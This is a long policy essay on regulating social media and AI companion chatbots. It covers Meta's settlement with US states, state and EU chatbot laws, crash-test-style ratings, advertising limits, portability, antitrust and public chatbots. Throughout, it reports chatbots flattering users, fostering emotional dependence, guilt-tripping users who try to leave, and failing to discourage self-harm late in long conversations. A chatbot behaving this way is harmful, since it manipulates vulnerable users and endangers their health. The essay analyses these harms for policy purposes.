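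TikTok has settled with one state, Alabama. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reports that on 25 September, shortly before a trial was due to begin, the company agreed to pay the state and add safety features for teenagers. TikTok will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Some of the wording matches Meta's agreement, but Keller found the product commitments weak by comparison.

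Alabama therefore has $183.8 million at stake in whether other states accept a deal with TikTok. If they accept terms as weak as Alabama's, those terms may not count as equivalent to Meta's, in which case Meta's stricter limits won't take effect. Alabama also signed Meta's settlement, which has a clause on better terms intended to treat competitors equally. That clause can lower the standard as well as raise it, because Meta could use it to ask Alabama for some of what TikTok got, though the two sides would probably disagree about which terms were better.

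Meta's letter gives its rivals little reason to follow. While only Meta has to block teenagers at night, they can spend that time on another app. Meta's limits tighten only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all follow, so any one of them can prevent that by refusing. They have a stronger reason to settle if they expect to lose in court. Clay Calvert, a technology policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal gives Google and TikTok a clear way to avoid future lawsuits by the states, but that they might object to the design changes or the price.

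### Why would Meta pay for its rivals to change?

Meta presents the clause as the answer to a collective action problem. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that the protections will fully work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also called it "an industry-wide problem". Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, accepted that one company acting voluntarily isn't enough, but asked why it took a lawsuit to get Meta to agree.

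Others think Meta wants to burden its competitors. A technology law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) called the settlement an attempt to restrict TikTok and YouTube. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, point out that the settlement could bring rivals under the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact. AEI lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms, in which a company uses a lawsuit to shape the rules for its whole industry. Keller describes the extra money as a bounty for state officials who impose particular rules on Meta's competitors, and found no precedent for it.

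We can't infer the company's motive from the $5 billion offer. In the two-firm game, a company that has to be cautious alone earns 4 and would earn 10 if its rival had to be cautious too. It would therefore pay up to 6 to have the rival face the same requirement, whether it cared about its users or only about profit. For Meta, $5 billion is about 3% of one year's revenue. If matching rules kept even a small part of its advertising from moving to TikTok and YouTube over ten years, the payment would be worth making.

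The rules a company chooses are better evidence of its motives. A company that wanted only to reduce harm would choose the most effective rules, even if they cost it more than they cost its competitors. Meta's settlement limits teenagers' time, which reduces the number of ads Meta can show them. But it leaves infinite scroll in place, and personalised recommendations remain unless a teenager switches them off. Meta seems to have accepted real costs while protecting the parts of its business that matter most to it. The states also negotiated these terms, so they reflect more than Meta's preferences.

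Critics of Meta also say the settlement proves it could have acted years ago. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had always had the resources to protect children better. The guaranteed terms support her claim, because Meta agreed to this first set of limits with no promise that any competitor would follow. The changes were therefore technically possible, and Meta could afford to make them alone.

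But a company that can afford a change may still have no reason to make it. Before the lawsuits, blocking teenagers at night would have cost Meta advertising revenue and sent users to its rivals. By August 2026, the alternative to blocking them was a trial in which, the states argued, penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Competition helps explain why Meta waited but doesn't excuse the delay, because Biedscheid found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms in ways that harmed teenagers.

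These readings can all be true. A safety rule can help both teenagers and the company that proposes it, so evidence that Meta benefits doesn't show that the rule is bad. The more serious objection is that Meta and the attorneys general wrote a rule for companies that took no part in the negotiations. Keller argues that such private deals let officials obtain restrictions the First Amendment would stop them from imposing by law, without giving the public, including children, a chance to challenge them. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressed a company to restrict speech that they couldn't restrict directly.

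These objections are weaker for a night-time block than for a rule about what teenagers may read, because the block applies to every opinion equally. But it still stops a 16-year-old from following a protest after bedtime, and age checks can require adults to give up their anonymity. Meta's obligations end after ten years, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks legislation on the main causes of harm could last longer.

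The institute wants to judge the settlement by whether young people become measurably safer. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is therefore unlikely to see the figures. Even complete figures from Meta would show only that teenagers were spending less time on its apps. Researchers would also need TikTok's data to find out whether those teenagers were sleeping more or using TikTok instead.

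## Can safety rules for every chatbot remove the pressure to compete on harm?

Meta's settlement becomes stricter only if its competitors accept similar terms, but a law can bind all the companies whether or not they agree. Setting such a minimum standard is a middle position between blaming the product and blaming the market because, like the car safety rules of the 1960s, it regulates how companies build a product but applies to all of them at once.

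In the two-firm game, a law against the harmful design would leave both companies better off if both obeyed it. But each could gain 3 by secretly breaking the law while its rival obeys, so the law works only if the expected fine is more than 3. A fine of 30 is enough if regulators catch more than one breach in ten. If they catch only one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 300.

A rule also removes the pressure only from the features it covers. Suppose 2 of the 3 come from affectionate language and 1 from memory. If the law forbids only affectionate language, both companies will keep using memory to win each other's users. The main proposals therefore have important differences in what they require and how anyone would notice a breach.

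| Kind of rule | What a company must do | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis duties | Tell users they are talking to a machine and refer suicidal users to help | Anyone with an account can check |
| Limits on design | Avoid features that create dependence | Long tests or the company's own records |
| Approval and recall | Show that a chatbot is safe before launch, and repair or withdraw it if it proves harmful | An agency reviews trials, then reports of harm |
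| Public ratings | Nothing, unless a law adds duties | Independent testers compare products |
| Systemic risk duty | Assess and reduce the risks of the whole service | Auditors, researchers and regulators check the company's work |

### Reminders and crisis procedures

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also makes companies remind users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. In California, companies must give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and injured Californians can sue for at least $1,000 per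 violation.

Companies are unlikely to leave out a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, because anyone can check whether it appears. But most conversations end long before a three-hour reminder is due. Ms. A didn't mistake ChatGPT for a person anyway, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies were just as influential when people thought an AI had written them.

The duty to refer suicidal users to help addresses a more serious failing. *DelusionEval* found that chatbots often don't discourage self-harm, especially late in a long conversation. A company could publish a sensible procedure that works at the start of a conversation but fails after several hours, and regulators would discover this only by testing long conversations.

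Both laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Suicide and psychosis are rare enough that a year of figures from one state would probably not reveal a modest improvement. Companies may also apply the same safeguards across the country, which would be good for users but would leave researchers with no unprotected state for comparison. From July 2027 companies must report to California how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures won't show whether the users were safer afterwards.

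Some states have gone further. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings policy brief, describes a Washington law of March 2026 that prohibits manipulative engagement features. A Virginia bill would stop companies from putting retention ahead of users' well-being, and one in North Carolina would bar them from fostering emotional dependence. These measures cover designs that a reminder does not change, but violations are harder to detect because a single affectionate reply proves little. Regulators would need to know what a company measured in its A/B tests and which version it chose.

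Bernstein expects design rules to survive a free speech challenge because they regulate how a product functions rather than which opinions it expresses. As in the lawsuits, this argument is easier to defend for rules on break reminders than for rules on sycophancy.

The People-First Model Chatbot Bill, a template for state legislators, deals mainly with data, false claims and liability. EPIC, a privacy group that wrote the bill with two other organisations, says it would limit the use of conversations to profile people and ban training on minors' messages. Companies would also have to stop their chatbots from posing as qualified doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill, and legislators have introduced it in several states. None of the provisions EPIC describes directly limits sycophancy. A company could follow the data rules and still sell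 a flattering chatbot, though it might have to pay for any injuries the chatbot caused.

When Bernstein wrote in May 2026, Congress was considering several chatbot bills but had passed none. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from chatbots that simulate human relationships, while the CHAT Act would let minors use them with a parent's consent. A federal law could also replace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and to call for legislation overriding them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the exception suggests that protections for children are more secure than New York's reminders for adults.

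Regulators can also use existing laws. In a guide written with three former federal officials, EPIC explains how the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can apply the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices to companies that exaggerate a chatbot's safety. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. Such inquiries can uncover the records that a design rule depends on, but they don't set a standard for the industry.

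### Approval before launch, recall afterwards

Bernstein wants governments to treat companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a chatbot sold as a friend isn't regulated as one, however it affects people's health. Bernstein's proposal would base that decision on the chatbot's effects instead of its maker's intention.

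Recall is the more urgent half of the plan because so many people already use these chatbots. An agency could order a company to repair or withdraw a harmful chatbot, and companies would have to report signs of harm and changes in how people use their products. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, since manufacturers know that the regulator could force them to act. Carmakers already fix some faults with remote software updates, and chatbot companies could do the same. OpenAI in effect carried out a voluntary recall when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

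Recall suits rare harms better than approval does, because a trial can miss them. If a trial of 3,000 people produces no case of psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. (This upper limit, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of participants.) At that rate, 800,000 people would be affected on a service with 800 million users.

Approval is also slow compared with how quickly chatbots change. A chatbot's behaviour can change without a new release, as ChatGPT-5's did, so an agency would have to decide which changes were large enough to need another trial.

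Bernstein argues that bills that critics call bans, such as the GUARD Act, are really recalls, because a company can return to the market with a redesigned chatbot. In the United States, more than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. The comparison with drug approval only partly holds, because the GUARD Act contains no procedure for showing that a companion chatbot is safe for teenagers, though a company could escape the bill by making its chatbot less like a companion.

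### Ratings modelled on crash tests

Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test companion chatbots and publish the results. It would be modelled on Euro NCAP, a non-profit that has rated the safety of new cars since 1997. At the time, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test, and the car industry's association told the European Parliament that there was little room to improve further. Euro NCAP had no power to force changes, but buyers, fleet managers and insurers paid attention to its ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and Rover stopped making it.

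In real crashes, five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Euro NCAP estimates that it helped save 78,000 lives in its first two decades. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ratings, because five-star cars may also be newer or heavier, and legal standards rose over the same years.

Chatbot testers would play people in distress and score how each product handles a crisis, how much it flatters them and how it responds when they try to leave. *DelusionEval* and the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could serve as early versions of these tests. Testers wouldn't need to see anyone's private conversations, since they can open accounts like any customer. Goutbeek wants the law to stop companies from obstructing testers and to make companies show consumers their scores.

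The testers would have to test the version the public uses, because a chatbot can behave differently through the programming interface. They would also have to test in several languages, because safeguards may be weaker outside English. Companies could train their chatbots on published scenarios, so the testers would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them often.

A larger problem is that few chatbot users expect to become attached, whereas car buyers know they might crash. By Gabaix and Laibson's reasoning, a good rating might win a company few customers. Ratings would probably have more influence on people who choose for others, such as parents and schools. They could also help legislators set a minimum standard, because a high score for one chatbot shows what is technically possible.

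### Judging the whole service

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess the risks of the service as a whole, while other rules deal with single pieces of content. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion messages a day and gives a dangerous reply to one in a million. That makes 1,000 dangerous replies a day, each of which looks like an isolated mistake. In assessing the whole service, the company would examine who receives these replies and whether part of the design, such as a weakness in long conversations, makes them more likely.

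A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU qualifies for designation. Once it is designated, the company has four months to comply with the stricter duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company must assess the risks that the service's design and algorithms create, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must reduce the risks it finds, submit to an independent audit and publish reports. Approved researchers can request data to check whether the measures are adequate. A breach can cost the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

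The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people use ChatGPT for ordinary chat, and whether the designation covers chat is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for including it, because OpenAI must also assess systems "related" to search. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. If chat is excluded, the rules may not protect someone who talks all night about a dead brother, because that conversation may never trigger a search.

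Even if the duty covers chat, it doesn't set a minimum standard for every chatbot. A companion app with a few million European users would fall below the threshold, however attached those users were to it. Goutbeek adds that a standalone chatbot fits the DSA's definitions badly, because legislators wrote them for services that pass on what other people publish.

Social media companies have had the duty for years, but addictive designs haven't disappeared. Goutbeek blames this partly on the burden of proof, since regulators have to show that a design creates a systemic risk and that the company's response was inadequate. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. It bans purposefully manipulative systems, but purpose is hard to prove when a chatbot learned to flatter people during training.

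### Two European proposals

The European Commission has since proposed two laws that would apply more directly to chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, covers companion chatbots and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations.

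Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds problems with both rules. A chatbot might tell a lonely child that it missed them and will always be there. No single conversation looks harmful, so the company has to predict the effect of months of them. A chatbot without memory also forgets that a child mentioned suicide the night before. The proposal allows an exception for safety, but a company using it would have to keep some of a child's most sensitive disclosures. The proposal's article on chatbots also doesn't expressly mention training, the source of much of their agreeable manner.

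The proposal for the Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. No company will have to comply before late 2027. The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every business that deals with consumers online, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then reach a chatbot that keeps people talking without selling them anything.

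The rule on addictive features is weaker. It covers autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI, and largely requires companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having companies turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules.

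Letting users turn off a chatbot's warmth is a poor defence against attachment, because the people most attached to it are the least likely to use the setting. If companies are competing for those people, an optional setting leaves most of the competitive pressure in place. The same proposal bans ten deceptive practices outright, including fake notifications, so the Commission could also have written a firmer rule for the worst addictive features.

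ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The definition is certainly vague, and companies can't tell what they must do to comply with it. But a safety rule doesn't need a medical diagnosis. Regulators could test for the pattern that Kirk and colleagues measured, in which people want to use a product more but like it less, and this test would rarely cover books people enjoy.

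### Chatbots that the rules miss

New York's law applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, and the maker of a general assistant can argue that it did not design its product to do that. But many people come to rely on such assistants without having looked for a companion, so Goutbeek would define the category by how people use a chatbot. A company whose product people turn to for emotional support would owe them a duty of care, unless it actively discouraged such use. This would close the gap, but it would also give companies a reason to turn distressed people away.

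Simulated users can't show what months of conversation do to real people. Companies have that information, but in Europe they have few obligations to share it. Goutbeek explains that a clinical study of psychiatric patients there would require the chatbot to be approved as a medical device, although the same patients can already use it at home. Bernstein's reporting duty would help, since companies already collect data on use for their own purposes. A regulator could ask how many people talk to a chatbot for more than four hours a day, and would not need to read anyone's messages.

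Rules can also favour large companies. Suppose testing and monitoring cost $2 million a year for any chatbot. A company with 100 million users pays 2 cents per user, and one with 100,000 users pays $20. If small companies close, the survivors face less competition, perhaps including from firms that earn their money in less harmful ways. The KIDS Act would exempt small firms from monitoring their chatbots after launch, but a firm with 20 employees can have a million users attached to its chatbot. An exemption based on the number of users would make more sense. A public testing body would also lower small firms' costs by doing some of the work for them.

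Some sellers will ignore the law. Bernstein suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove unlawful companion apps from their American stores, and mentions that the United States has used payment companies to restrict online gambling. Neither method would stop someone from running a downloaded model such as Euryale at home. How much this matters depends on how many people would do so. If a tenth of the restricted hours moved to an unregulated chatbot that was twice as harmful, the rule would still remove 80% of the harm those hours had caused.

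### Teenagers who lose a source of help

A ban on companion chatbots for minors would also take away whatever help the chatbots give them. Bernstein cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support, friendship or other personal conversations. The brief also cites a study in which 3% of students using Replika reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students may have been wrong about what stopped the thoughts, but if some were right, a ban could lead to some deaths even if it prevented others.

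Bernstein replies that the bans would still let teenagers use chatbots that don't simulate companionship, and that companions get harder to remove the longer people have had them. The first point does little for a teenager who wants a sympathetic listener and can't confide in anyone at home. The second is more persuasive, because users who had grown attached to Replika's and OpenAI's products grieved when the companies changed them.

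Duties like California's put less of this help at risk. A teenager there can keep talking to a companion, as long as the company provides the reminders and refers suicidal users to a crisis service. Legislators could add narrow bans on particular designs, such as replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which Goutbeek wants to prohibit. No teenager would lose a source of help under that rule, and testers could find breaches by saying goodbye to a chatbot and checking its reply.

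## What would changing the market itself involve?

Even if the law stops a company from making users feel guilty for leaving, the company may still earn more when they stay. Reforming the market means changing who pays for a chatbot, how easily people can leave it, how many companies compete or who owns them. Before ChatGPT existed, legal scholars were already arguing about whether social media needed such reforms.

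### Loyalty or less power?

In *Fixing Social Media’s Grand Bargain* (2018), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin described a bargain in which people get free services and companies watch them and sell advertisers access to them. He thought this encouraged companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users. He wanted to keep the bargain but make companies fiduciaries, who, like doctors and lawyers, have a legal duty to be loyal to the people who depend on them. Companies would have to protect users' data, take care not to harm them and avoid profiting at their expense. A company that used someone's data to get them addicted would break the duty of loyalty, even if its terms of service allowed it. Balkin opposed banning targeted advertising, although he admitted that it creates a "perpetual conflict of interest".

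In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, doubted that such duties could deal with the companies' market power or with business models built on surveillance. In a summary for ProMarket, a blog about competition, they pointed out that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so they saw little reason for the company to put users first unless it gave up the advertising that Balkin wanted to keep. They also rejected the comparison with doctors, because a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, while Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with their friends.

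They also worried that lawmakers would impose the duties and do nothing more. Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* quotes their view that governments could either impose duties or target the companies' dominance, "but very likely we cannot do both".

Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, answered that the duties were consistent with what directors owe shareholders. He said they were no substitute for antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and agreements that limit competition, but warned that antitrust alone might make some threats to privacy worse. In his earlier essay he had argued that users would need the same protection from twelve Facebooks as from one. He also proposed that, in return for Section 230's protection against lawsuits over users' posts, platforms would accept the duties, let other companies' apps connect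 to theirs if those apps accepted the duties too, and open their algorithms to government inspection.

Balkin has a good answer on shareholders, because directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits. In the two-firm game, a duty of loyalty would make both companies cautious if breaking it carried an expected penalty above 3, even if their business models stayed the same. But those models would still reward harmful designs, so regulators would have to catch each new one. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore strongest for harms that are hard to detect, such as sycophancy.

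The comparison with doctors suits chatbots better than it suited Facebook. Chatbots give individual advice, often need private information to do so, and have millions of paying users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies take on these duties when they design a chatbot to seem like an understanding adviser, and would then have to put users' interests above engagement. A chatbot funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to anyone asking about business loans. Erickson concedes that contradicting users may reduce engagement in the short run, but expects loyalty to build trust over time. Balkin's proposed trade would work less well for chatbots, because Section 230 may not protect the companies that make them.

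### Limits and taxes on advertising

Advertising rules are meant to stop companies from profiting from long or intimate free conversations. The *People-First Chatbot Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid companies to use conversations to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to customise the ad. Goutbeek would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support. Senator Edward Markey has proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors.

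Suppose each reply costs a company one cent and earns it two from targeted ads. The company makes a cent on every extra reply, so it has a reason to prolong conversations. If the law banned targeted ads, and untargeted ones earned only half a cent per reply, the company would lose half a cent each time and would want free users to talk less. A 60% tax on advertising revenue would also make each reply unprofitable, because the company would keep only 0.8 of the two cents. An ordinary tax on profits wouldn't, because the company would still keep part of the extra cent.

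OpenAI might respond to a ban on advertising by ending free access, taking a commission on sales, or trying harder to win and keep subscribers. A ban also would not have prevented the harms of 2025, because ChatGPT had no ads then. The main argument for limiting advertising is that it would stop a new incentive from taking hold.

Limits on advertising can also affect people who never see an ad. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), a single company offers several plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Quality can mean a more capable model, more computation per answer or a larger allowance of messages. A user's benefit from a plan is

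benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

where θ is how much the user values quality, from 0 to 1, and q is the quality the company supplies. The amount of advertising, α, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and δ is the share of the chatbot's usefulness that maximum advertising destroys. Ads might do this by biasing recommendations or by making people reluctant to share details. Higher quality costs the company more but also makes its ads more valuable, for example because a better model can match them to users more closely.

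The company can't tell how much any one person values quality, so it has to design plans that people will sort themselves into. Without advertising, it gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because a plan cheap enough for them would tempt better-paying customers to switch to it. Advertising can make some of the users in that half profitable to serve.

In one of Ji and colleagues' illustrative settings, maximum advertising reduces the chatbot's usefulness by 60%. Their formulas imply that about 42% of users are better off than if the company sold only ad-free subscriptions, 33% are worse off and 25% see no change. Everyone on the ad-free plans is among those worse off. Advertising makes the middle plans less useful, which leaves these subscribers with a worse alternative and lets the company charge them more. The customer who values quality most pays about 5% more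 for the same service.

A moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than either a ban or no limit. Ji and colleagues give an example in which maximum advertising destroys 90% of the chatbot's usefulness.

| Advertising the law allows | Total benefit to consumers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0417 |
| Up to 78% of the maximum | 0.0490 |
| No limit | 0.0316 |

The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful but leaves enough revenue to pay for them. They also become better alternatives to the expensive plans, so the company has to offer its best customers a better deal. But a tighter limit isn't always better for consumers. As the limit tightens from 78% to a complete ban, their benefit at some point falls before rising again, because the company stops serving many low-value users before the gains from removing ads make up for it. In the earlier setting, with 60% degradation, even a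 slight limit would reduce consumers' total benefit.

The example shows that a moderate limit can be best, but not that it would be best for ChatGPT. OpenAI puts its ads outside the answers, so they probably reduce the answers' usefulness by much less than 90%. The model also includes only one company, so it can't show how a limit would affect competition.

More importantly, the model leaves out the harm that this dispute is about. It defines benefit as usefulness minus price and subtracts nothing for dependence or illness. A larger message allowance always counts as an improvement, even for someone who uses it to talk all night about a dead brother. In the model, a ban gives consumers only about 15% less benefit than the moderate limit. If the ads still allowed under the limit caused harm greater than that difference, and a ban would prevent it, the ban would be better.

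### Letting people take their history with them

Data portability and interoperability could weaken the link between attachment and revenue by making it easier for users to leave a service. Portability lets users move their data to another company. Interoperability lets different companies' services work together, as when someone reaches a rival's chatbot through WhatsApp. The *People-First Chatbot Act* would entitle users to download their conversations in a format that people and machines can read, and would bar companies from charging them more or giving them worse service for doing so.

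In the version of the two-firm game where harmed users can leave, those users are together worth 10 to the company, and the harmful design gains it 3. The company therefore becomes cautious if more than 30% of them notice the harm and move to a safer rival. If portability raised that share from 25% to 35%, the company would lose 3.5 by keeping the harmful design, more than it gains. But portability also makes it easier for attached users to leave a cautious company for a warmer one. If that raised the gain from the harmful design to 4, the company would keep the design, because the gain would exceed the 3.5 it loses.

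The evidence for portability is indirect. Replika and OpenAI gave in to users who were attached to a particular product, but many of those users wanted the old personality back, and a file of old conversations can't guarantee that. The file might also carry a delusion into the next chatbot. A careful company might then want to start afresh even if its new customer wants to continue the old relationship.

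Privacy is another difficulty. *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, observes that access to data can both drive competition and reduce privacy. A chatbot history may include details of a friend's illness or a partner's secrets, and neither person agreed to the transfer. Balkin's condition that connecting apps accept the same duties of loyalty would reduce this risk, but it would exclude some of the new competitors the reform is meant to help.

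### Antitrust action and separation

Antitrust authorities have begun to rule on chatbots. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether excluding them broke the law. It objected to terms that left Meta's own chatbot as the only one on WhatsApp. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta had offered to admit competitors for a fee, which the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called "not economically sustainable for competitors". Meta said it would appeal, and complained that other European businesses would be subsidising free access for OpenAI and other large companies.

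The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The order can last until June 2029, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue.

If Meta's chatbot is the only one on WhatsApp, it benefits from WhatsApp's network effects, which most chatbots lack. The order weakens this advantage but doesn't require the chatbots to be safe, so a flattering companion could benefit from it as much as a careful assistant.

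American courts have been reluctant to break up companies. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and Gemini chatbot, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Two months later Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. He found that the FTC hadn't proved Meta has a monopoly, partly because Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. If he was right, competition did not prevent the harms to teenagers for which New Mexico and the other states sued Meta.

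Breaking up a company can mean splitting it into competitors or separating different lines of business. In the two-firm game, splitting a company that owned both chatbots would make both harmful, because each new owner could gain by taking the other's users. Separating a chatbot from an advertising business would stop the chatbot's owner from using conversations to sell ads elsewhere. But the chatbot company would also lose any money the advertising business had provided, and might depend more on attached subscribers to survive.

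Antitrust law can also miss harm that companies cause without an agreement. In Affonso's shopping simulation, the platform and six sellers harmed shoppers without ever communicating. Collusion cases usually need evidence of coordination, and there was none here. Splitting the sellers into separate companies wouldn't have helped, because they were already separate.

### Public and non-profit chatbots

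A public chatbot would remove the owner's need to earn money from users. Governments could fund one directly or pay a non-profit to run it. Balkin considered public alternatives to social media and search engines, including a basic public network on which private groups would build their own moderation systems. A public chatbot could work similarly, with the government paying for the computing and independent organisations deciding how it answers.

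A public chatbot wouldn't have to be expensive by government standards. At one cent a reply, answering ten messages a day from each of ten million people would cost $365 million a year. Developing a model would add to that, though a public body could start from one that anyone can download.

Balkin's main objection was surveillance. He feared that the government would collect the data instead of Facebook, and doubted that police and national security officials would give up access to it. The danger is greater with chatbots, because people tell them things they would not post online. The *People-First Chatbot Act* would generally require a government body to get a warrant before forcing a chatbot company to hand over conversations. A public chatbot would need a further rule to stop officials from looking at records the government already held.

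Public ownership would not guarantee an honest chatbot either. Its developers might still train it on users' approval, and a minister who wanted to show it was popular might judge it by how many people used it. A non-profit could later seek investors, as OpenAI did. The most attached users might also prefer a warmer commercial companion.

Still, a public chatbot could be useful even if most people never chose it. A company with different motives can improve the mix of advice available, by the reasoning in Collina and colleagues' theorems. A public chatbot would also provide something close to the payment test. If it were trained by similar methods and became just as sycophantic as commercial ones, revenue probably wouldn't be the main cause of the sycophancy.

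### Agreements between rivals

Companies could also agree to give up harmful designs. In the two-firm game, this would raise each company's profit from 7 to 10, but each could still gain by cheating. To catch cheating, they might ask an outside laboratory to test the versions that customers use.

An agreement that protects users may also protect the companies from competition. Suppose several companies agreed to limit free users to 20 messages a day to prevent dependence. The limit might help some heavy users, but it would also cut the companies' computing costs and push people towards paid plans. An antitrust authority couldn't easily tell whether the companies had agreed to the limit to protect users or to make more money.

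American courts are suspicious of the argument that competition endangers safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to compete on price by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. A case from the car industry is another reason for caution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls through a supposedly cooperative research programme. The carmakers settled without admitting the conspiracy.

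Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies can usually warn each other about a newly discovered danger or develop a common test, as long as each decides for itself what to sell. They can also generally lobby together for a law that would make their agreement a minimum standard, binding even companies that had refused to join. A legislature could exempt a narrow safety agreement from antitrust law, but it should probably require the companies to publish the terms.

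Rivals are also likely to agree on whatever costs them least. Meta's settlement with the states shows the problem, although it is a legal settlement that its competitors haven't joined. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC objects that many of the terms overlap with features Meta already claimed to offer, while the company can still use behavioural data to keep people on its apps. EPIC would limit that data, by default, to what users have expressly said they want to see. This would affect the business model more than another time limit would, and companies would have much less reason to volunteer for it.

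### Is the problem rivalry or lock-in?

These reforms can work against each other. Creating more competitors or making it easier to leave would help if companies neglect safety because their users feel unable to leave, but it could increase the pressure to flatter users if companies do so for fear of losing them. Khan and Pozen hoped that weakening dominant companies would encourage competition on privacy, but companies compete on safety only if users notice the difference and care about it.

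The same company might use warmth to attract new users and then rely on their attachment to keep them. In that case, a minimum standard should come before measures to increase competition, because once the law rules out the most harmful designs, new companies have to compete on something else. This is close to Balkin's view that duties and antitrust belong together.

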